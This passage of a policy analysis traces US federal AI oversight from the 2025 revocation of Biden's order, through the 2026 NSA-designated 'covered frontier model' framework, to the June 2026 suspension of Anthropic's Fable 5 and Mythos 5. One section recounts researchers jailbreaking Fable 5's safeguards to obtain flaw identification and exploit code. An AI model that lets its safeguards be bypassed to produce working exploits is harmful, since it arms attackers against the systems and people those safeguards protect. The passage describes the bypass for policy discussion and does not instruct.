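Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which concerned only AI. Section 5 required the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to review all actions taken under the 2023 order. If an action hindered American "global AI dominance", the agency responsible had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. In the meantime, agencies were to grant all exemptions their existing rules permitted.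 The order named only two specific actions, both budget office memoranda on the government's own use and purchase of AI. It did not mention the reporting duty or NIST's guidance.

The legal date of the revocation is January 20, because section 5 of Executive Order 14179, issued on January 23, already calls Biden's 2023 order "revoked". The White House's January 23 fact sheet and a December 2025 order on state AI laws nevertheless credit Executive Order 14179 with the revocation.

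The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) justified the revocation by saying that the 2023 order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" and "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. Executive Order 14179 added that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In December 2025, Trump called the 2023 order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

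"Paralyze" is hard to defend as a description of the reporting duty, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected light paperwork and a report could not stop a release. The charge of control makes more sense as a prediction that reports would lead to demands. None of these statements explains what was wrong with telling the government about a model's hacking ability in particular.

### The ledger

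| Item | Status on January 20, 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Definition in section 3(k) | In force | Ended, though other documents still use the wording |
| Reporting duty | In force, after one survey | Ended |
| Reporting rule of September 2024 | Proposed | Never became final |
| NIST guidance on misuse | Second draft, five days old | Left unfinished |
| Cloud-provider rule | Proposed | AI reports lost their basis; identity checks kept theirs |
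| AISI | Operating | Renamed CAISI in June 2025 |
| Testing agreements | Signed with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary testing continued, with more developers |
| National security memorandum of October 2024 | In force | Rescinded on June 5, 2026 |
| AI Action Plan | Did not exist | Published in July 2025 |

### What ended

Biden had created the reporting duty by instructing the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports. Once Trump withdrew that instruction, the Secretary no longer had to require them, and the definition and the computing thresholds lost their legal effect.

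The government's power to ask for the same information did not depend on Biden's 2023 order. The proposed reporting rule, as printed in the Federal Register, listed three sources of authority: the Defense Production Act, President Obama's 2012 order delegating powers under that Act, and the 2023 order. Trump revoked only the 2023 order. The bureau's general survey regulations were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026. The day after the revocation, the new administration could have tried sending AI companies another mandatory survey to find out which models could write exploits.

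Companies' answers to the January 2024 survey also stayed confidential, because the confidentiality rule came from the Defense Production Act. The revocation therefore made public nothing more about what companies had reported on hacking.

### What had never taken effect

The September 2024 reporting rule was still a proposal when Trump took office, so his administration could leave it unfinished. A final rule would have been harder to rescind, as a separate rule on AI exports shows.

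In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and the weights of some AI models. The law firm Thompson Hine reports in *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the department announced in May that it was rescinding the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. But after a ruling by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, another law firm, Pillsbury, advised exporters that the rule "remains codified and legally in effect". Pillsbury recommended that they keep checking their transactions against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

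A finished reporting rule could have ended up in the same position, with lawyers advising companies to comply while the government showed no interest. It would then have produced very little information about hacking, because companies would have had to report test results only in answer to the bureau's questions. If officials stopped asking, they would learn that a large training run was under way but not what the model could do.

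NIST's guidance on misuse had a second mandate, which the revocation left in force. A national security memorandum of October 2024 gave AISI 180 days, or until April 22, 2025, to issue guidance on the risks of dual-use foundation models. One required topic was how to measure capabilities relevant to "the automation of offensive cyber operations". Comments on the second draft closed five weeks before the deadline, but AISI produced no final version. The revocation alone therefore doesn't explain why the guidance was not finished, although staff had little reason to hurry with a document about a term the new president had just removed from the law.

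The cloud-provider rule's requirement to report foreign customers who train powerful models came from section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order and lost its basis when that order was revoked. The rule's other requirement, to verify foreign customers' identities, came from Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. Section 3 of the 2023 order, as published in the Federal Register, took its cloud definitions from Trump's order. Executive Order 14148 revoked only Biden's actions, so it left Executive Order 13984 in place. Under that order, the Commerce Department could still make a cloud company check who a foreign customer is, but it would probably need a new instruction to make the company report that the customer is training a model useful for hacking.

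### The safety institute and its agreements

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) continued after the revocation because it tested models with their developers' consent and did not depend on the order's reporting requirement. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name.

Cyber testing continued under the new name, CAISI. In June 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described CAISI's work as testing models before release for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum had listed the same three areas, along with the risk of AI systems acting autonomously. It had also asked for attention to privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate.

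AISI signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements entitled NIST to "receive access to major new models" from each company before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They did not require anyone to publish the results, though AISI published detailed reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also did not cover every company building frontier models. By June 2026, CAISI had agreements with a larger group, which Davis Wright Tremaine called "major AI developers", but joining was still voluntary.

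The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made this testing part of the new administration's policy, although companies were no longer required to tell officials whether their models could hack. The plan, which Executive Order 14179 had requested within 180 days, recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, including cyber risks. *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders*, by the law firm Wiley, noted that it also proposed a new center in the Department of Homeland Security for sharing information about AI security threats. Most coverage concentrated on deregulation, and TIME reported that the first part of the plan called for agencies to revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment".

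### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's most detailed instructions on cyber testing were in National Security Memorandum 25, which he signed on October 24, 2024. The text is in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It made AISI the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing, and it set deadlines that mostly fell after Biden left office:

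- By February 21, 2025, the National Security Agency (NSA) was to be able to run rapid classified tests of how much AI models could speed up offensive cyber operations.
- By April 22, AISI was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, including tests of their ability to aid such operations.
- By July 21, and every year afterward, AISI was to report to the president on its findings and on how good the available tests were.

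Agencies that tested AI systems had to share their results with AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency found that a dual-use foundation model could seriously harm public safety, AISI was to tell the developer and recommend what to do about it.

NSA testing would have addressed a weakness in the reporting duty. A company's own test shows only how well the model did on tasks the company chose. The NSA can compare a model's abilities with the methods intelligence services use, which it can't describe to the company's staff. But the testing depended on companies voluntarily handing over their models.

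The memorandum formally remained in force for more than 16 months after Trump revoked the order behind it. The January 2025 review of national security memoranda evidently left it in place, because Trump did not rescind it until June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the memorandum and its associated guidance. The tests were to be classified, so outsiders have little way of knowing whether the NSA met its February 2025 deadline.

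Two tasks in the new memorandum resemble earlier ones but have different purposes. The first directs the NSA and several departments to form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI technology from theft and from copying by distillation. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, which would mainly test the companies' defenses. The second calls for standard methods of testing AI systems for national security. Neither task mentions offensive cyber operations. The new memorandum does not mention CAISI and, unlike the old one, is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce.

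The nearest successor to the NSA's cyber-testing task is the classified test of models' cyber capabilities called for in the 2026 order, which Trump had signed three days earlier. The government had moved the task to a different document, so comparing only the two memoranda would wrongly suggest that it had given up the work.

### Where the definition lived on

The definition no longer has legal force of its own, but NIST's glossary and unfinished guidance still repeat its wording. The proposed reporting rule also copied the definition into section 702.7(c), with the cyber clause as one of the numbered examples. If BIS had finalized that rule, the cyber clause would have entered the Code of Federal Regulations, and an agency would have had to remove it formally.

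Other documents kept only the term, not the definition. The October 2024 memorandum used "dual-use foundation model" repeatedly, so for more than 16 months a presidential document in force relied on a term from a revoked one. Thompson Hine describes the export rule on model weights as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". "Closed-weight" narrows the label considerably, since the 2023 definition did not distinguish between models anyone can download and models a developer keeps to itself.

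Congress has shown more interest in testing than in the definition. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluation of some AI models before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers security testing of "frontier" models. The 2026 order also uses the term "covered frontier model". Policymakers seem to have settled on "frontier", the term used in the July 2023 research proposal that had influenced Biden's drafters.

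### What Commerce would have learned about Mythos Preview

Suppose Trump had not revoked the 2023 order and BIS had finished its rule, as proposed, by early 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic has not published a training calendar, so the training and testing dates here are invented. Assume that it planned the run by April 2025, trained the model from October 1, 2025 to mid-January 2026, and finished its cyber tests in early March. Assume also that training took more than 10^26 operations, which is likely, and that BIS sent its questions on the day each notice arrived.

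| Notice due | Answers due | What the answers could contain |
|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | May 15 | The training plan and how Anthropic would protect the run |
| July 15 | August 14 | Changes to the plan |
| October 15 | November 14 | Confirmation that training had begun, with current security measures |
| January 15, 2026 | February 14 | Who held the finished weights and how Anthropic protected them |
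| April 15 | May 15 | Cyber test results and related safeguards |

On this timeline, the Commerce Department would have known about the training run almost a year before the announcement, but it would have received the cyber results up to 38 days after the model's hacking ability became public.

The result depends on the testing date. If Anthropic had finished its cyber tests by February 14, the same rule would have required it to report the results 52 days before the announcement. An alert official could also have sent a follow-up question in March, which the company would have had a week to answer. But the proposal allowed such questions only to "clarify" earlier responses, and asking about tests that had not existed in February would have required a loose reading of that word. A requirement to report serious cyber results within a few days of obtaining them would have removed this dependence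 on the testing date.

The early notice would have been less useful than it sounds, because it would not have shown that this model would be exceptionally good at hacking. In April 2025, officials would have seen that Anthropic planned a very large training run, and they would probably have received similar notices from its competitors.

The reports on security would have been more useful, because Anthropic's limits on its customers would not have constrained someone who stole the model's weights. From May 2025 onward, officials could have asked how the company planned to prevent such a theft and offered help before the weights existed, but they could not have ordered the company to improve its security.

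The government had two other ways to learn about the model. The first was its agreement with Anthropic, which provided for access to major new models. Access could have been much better than a written report, because CAISI's staff could have tested Mythos Preview themselves. But the Congressional Research Service describes access before and after "public release", and Anthropic had decided not to release this model to the public. It is unclear whether the agreement required access in such a case, and its existence doesn't show what CAISI received or when. The second was Anthropic's announcement on April 7, which gave officials the main finding more than five weeks before the last deadline in the table. The UK AI Security Institute's tests soon confirmed much of that finding.

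The government therefore lost little information about a company as forthcoming as Anthropic. It would have lost more about a competitor that had signed no agreement and published nothing. The proposed rule would have required that competitor to give the same notices and answers on the same dates as Anthropic, and the government could have subpoenaed it if it refused. Without the rule, officials might have first learned what its model could do from a customer or a victim.

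### Was it a serious loss?

Critics can point out that the reporting duty gave nobody the power to hold back a dangerous model and let companies choose their own tests. Some supporters shared the concern about testing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, submitted *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) to the bureau. The comment asked for wider quarterly reports to give "a more valid representation of red-teaming results", and proposed a confidential channel for AI workers and a registry of large collections of chips.

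The critics are right about the quality of evidence on hacking, because voluntary access avoids the problem of companies choosing their own tests. In 2024, AISI and its British counterpart gave o1 and several other models the same puzzles under the same conditions, so an official could compare them directly. Two company reports that used different puzzles and different amounts of elicitation would not have allowed that comparison.

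Voluntary testing covers less than the duty would have, and it is most likely to miss the companies that officials know least about. xAI, whose Grok-3 was probably the first public model above the computing threshold, was not part of the August 2024 agreements. The duty would have applied to xAI because of the amount of computing it used alone, and would also have covered models that a company used only internally.

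A voluntary arrangement also depends on trust, because a company can withdraw when its results become alarming. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and it suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. A developer that has seen a competitor forced to suspend access to a model has a reason to share less. A legal duty to report would make it harder to withhold results, although the developer might respond by running fewer tests.

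The suspension also weakens the argument that reports were pointless without a power to block releases, because officials evidently found some way to act against a model they considered dangerous. Such a decision is better when it rests on test results and a description of the company's safeguards, both of which the reporting duty covered.

The least convincing argument for the old system is that a legal duty outlasts a company's goodwill. One line in an executive order ended this duty, while the voluntary testing continued under a new president and a new name. A duty in a statute would have been harder to end, and the Trump administration came part of the way toward one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, its priorities in late 2025 included exploring whether the country needed a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models, but the 2026 order did not take up the idea.

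The revocation ended the reports, which were the weaker of the government's two sources of evidence about hacking but the only one that covered every American developer above the threshold. The two sources worked best together, because CAISI could learn from the reports which unfamiliar companies were training large models and should be asked for access. From January 2025, CAISI had to find those companies by other means.

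## The 2026 test for covered frontier models

A "covered frontier model" is an AI model that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has designated based on a classified test of its cyber capabilities. President Trump introduced the term in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. The designation now serves one purpose of the old definition, which was to identify models whose hacking ability concerns the government. Unlike the 2023 reporting duty, it does not oblige a company to do anything. The developer of a covered model may choose whether to give the government early access to it.

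### From Mythos Preview to the June order

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the order as a response to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with officials on the new approach during the ten weeks before June 30, so the work began about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7.

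Trump called off a signing planned for May 21 because he thought the text regulated the industry too heavily. A leaked draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. The order he signed 12 days later was nearly the same, but it cut the window to the 30 days before a company gives the model to its first outside partners.

Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours to complete the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. But thirty days is a short time to find out how much a model improves with better scaffolding, which attackers may spend months working on after the release.

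### How a model becomes covered

The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 sets up a process with five steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a covered model.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model under development meets it.
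3. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose partners who will get the model early, to help secure critical infrastructure.

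Participation is optional for the developer. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model.

The 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, not the public. A bank or browser maker might then spend some weeks using the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before the public could try it. NIST's unfinished guidance had suggested giving defenders this head start.

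A designation can also identify a model as useful for defense. Section 2(c) directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The 2023 order dealt with dangerous models and defensive pilot programs in separate sections. The 2026 order uses one label for models that pose a risk and models that can help defenders. This makes sense, since a model that finds flaws well enough to concern the NSA should also be good at finding them for a hospital.

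### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the benchmark and a voluntary framework for using it. On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials briefed companies on it. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, and that people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

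The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether companies that used it could still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the British institute whose tests supplied much of the public evidence on Mythos Preview and the Astra models.

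It is therefore hard to tell who has joined, since a developer can attend a briefing without taking part. On June 30, Anthropic promised to give "designated government partners" early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Because the framework was not yet finished, the promise is evidence that Anthropic was willing to join, but not that it signed.

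There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since published tasks end up in training data and could reveal what the NSA knows about breaking into computers. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as the rules for choosing trusted partners, and the order doesn't require those parts to be secret. According to Nolan (2026), critics warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. A small developer that was not at the briefing has to decide whether to take part in the process without having read its terms.

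The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the separate problem that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, nobody outside the process could notice. The paper suggests that federally funded research centers with secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. This would take extra time and money, but it would let someone else check the evaluations while keeping the test questions secret.

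Public evidence from the American side may also have become scarcer. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. In 2024, anyone could read how Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 performed on each group of hacking tasks. NSA results are classified, although the order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

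### The two definitions compared

| | Dual-use foundation model (2023) | Covered frontier model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Cyber operations, weapons and evasion of human control, as examples | Cyber only |
| Test in the definition | High performance at seriously dangerous tasks | Reaching a threshold on a classified cyber benchmark |
| Trigger in practice | Mainly training compute | The benchmark |
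| Minimum size | Tens of billions of parameters | None stated |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce sets the technical conditions; companies apply them | The NSA director |
| Criteria | Public | Secret |
| Developer's obligation | Compulsory reports | None |
| Timing | From planning onward | Once there is a model to test |
| Safeguards | Disregarded | Not mentioned |
| Open weights | Covered on the same terms | Not mentioned |

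The largest improvement is the trigger, a 2026 benchmark that measures hacking ability directly instead of using training compute as a stand-in. It could cover GLM-5.2, which almost certainly fell below the compute threshold, and exclude Grok-3. It could also cover a small specialized model if the NSA chose to test it.

The drawback is delay, because the NSA cannot test a model before it exists. The order refers to models "under development", so a company could submit a partly trained version. But the company would have to choose to do so, and a low score halfway through training would be weak evidence about the finished model.

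The 2026 order is also much narrower. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus, but was poor at breaking into computers, would not be covered. Neither would a model that deceived its developers, unless it was also good at hacking. The words "such as by" let the 2023 definition cover dangers it did not list, and the 2026 term has no similar wording. CAISI still tests some models for biological and chemical risks by agreement, but those risks don't count toward the designation.

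Open-weight models fit the 2026 process awkwardly. Officials and companies discussed them at the August briefing, and Nvidia staff took part, but Axios' sources did not elaborate. The NSA can download a published model and run its benchmark without permission, so it could test a Chinese model as easily as an American one. Designating a model after publication would achieve little, because early access is useless once everyone has the weights. The process would be most useful for an American developer that had not yet published its model. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government set criteria for testing open-weight models before release, and the benchmark could serve that purpose if their developers chose to use it.

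### Claude Mythos 5 under both definitions

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of defenders in Project Glasswing with fewer safeguards. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

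Mythos 5 would very probably have met the 2023 definition. It is a large general-purpose model, and Anthropic describes it as able to both discover and exploit vulnerabilities. Fable 5 would have met it too, because the definition applied regardless of safeguards. If training took more than 10^26 operations, which is likely, Anthropic would have had to report to the Commerce Department on the training run, the security of the weights and any red-team results. Anthropic could still have released both versions on June 9.

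If the 2026 order's framework had been ready that spring, Anthropic could have asked for a determination. Mythos 5 seems likely to have been designated. The threshold is secret, but a test that excluded Mythos 5 would miss the kind of model that prompted the order. The answer for Fable 5 depends on whether the NSA tests a model with its safeguards on, which Section 3 leaves open. Filters that block hacking requests would also block much of the benchmark. Anthropic could then have given the government access from May 10, 30 days before the release to partners, or declined and still released both versions on June 9.

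Neither order would have given officials the power to stop the release. Three days later, the government used a different law to take both versions off the market.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to the two models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

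The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

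Anthropic later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker one. The jailbreak therefore added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic ran this test itself, on a finding that threatened its main product, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the comparison. The government's worry is easier to understand if officials feared that one small gap in the safeguards might lead to a larger one, which could expose the full ability of Mythos 5. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

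The company trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. On June 26, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting the models no longer required a license, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, after controls that had lasted 18 days.

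The department relied on export law, not on the June order. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement at once and without public notice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited section 744.22 of the export regulations and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology. The case for the suspension needs three premises:

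1. The models are technology that the department may control.
2. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States.
3. Letting someone use a model over the internet releases it to them.

The third premise is the weak one, because a user who types a question receives an answer but never sees the weights. The bureau wrote in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

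The government could answer that foreign companies use distillation to copy a model's abilities from its answers, so access amounts to a slow release. But experts can similarly work backward from a finished program to something like its source code, and the regulations still don't count sharing the finished program with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Section 744.22 was also an odd choice, because it concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, whereas the letter covered nearly all foreigners.

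Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, found the authority at least plausible. He thought it was clearest for a control on the model weights, but that would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and not its customers. At least one plaintiff sued on June 23, and the department withdrew the requirement a week later. On balance, the suspension had a weaker legal basis than the 2023 reporting duty, which used a well-established survey power.

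The Center for American Progress called the suspension a "stark contradiction" of the June order's promise not to require licenses. Legally, the two did not conflict, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorizes, not what other statutes allow. Just Security had argued that compulsory permits would fail in court without a plausible statute behind them. The department relied on an existing statute, and the controls ended before any court ruled on that use of it.

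### How voluntary is it?

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of trusted partners. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress argues that these steps, together with the suspension and the secret framework, amount to licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion from a different political position.

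The argument is persuasive about June, because a company that has just watched officials remove a competitor's product will find it hard to refuse a request. It is less conclusive about the framework, which was not finished until August. The administration could reply that a settled process would make improvised bans less likely. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI disliked the case-by-case approach and were pressing officials to codify the reviews. The framework gives the companies only part of what they asked for, because outsiders cannot read it.

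One argument for voluntary terms is speed, since companies that cooperate can share models without waiting for Congress. Trump's order also describes burdensome regulation as a threat to American innovation. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says that CAISI already tests models by agreement and that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a tool of political power. The suspension partly supports that fear, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models and reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models from other companies. But officials acted without a licensing law. The episode is a poor argument against such a law, because a statute with a published standard and a right of appeal would have given them less room to pick a target.

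The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary process could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would attract hackers. Critics had raised the same objection to the 2023 reports. Participants might face more probing questions about their training data and red-team results, which gives the least careful companies the most reason not to take part.

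Compulsory testing would close the first of these gaps. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal evaluation program before deploying them. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Both proposals are much stricter than the 2023 order.

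The administration has so far preferred promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord commits them to internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and to outside audits. In December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

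An auditor could test a model's hacking ability, but none of the dated commitments specifically calls for a cyber test. Unlike the NSA, the auditors will work for the companies they examine. The accord's main value for cyber testing may be its membership, which includes xAI, a company that was not part of the first testing agreements in 2024.
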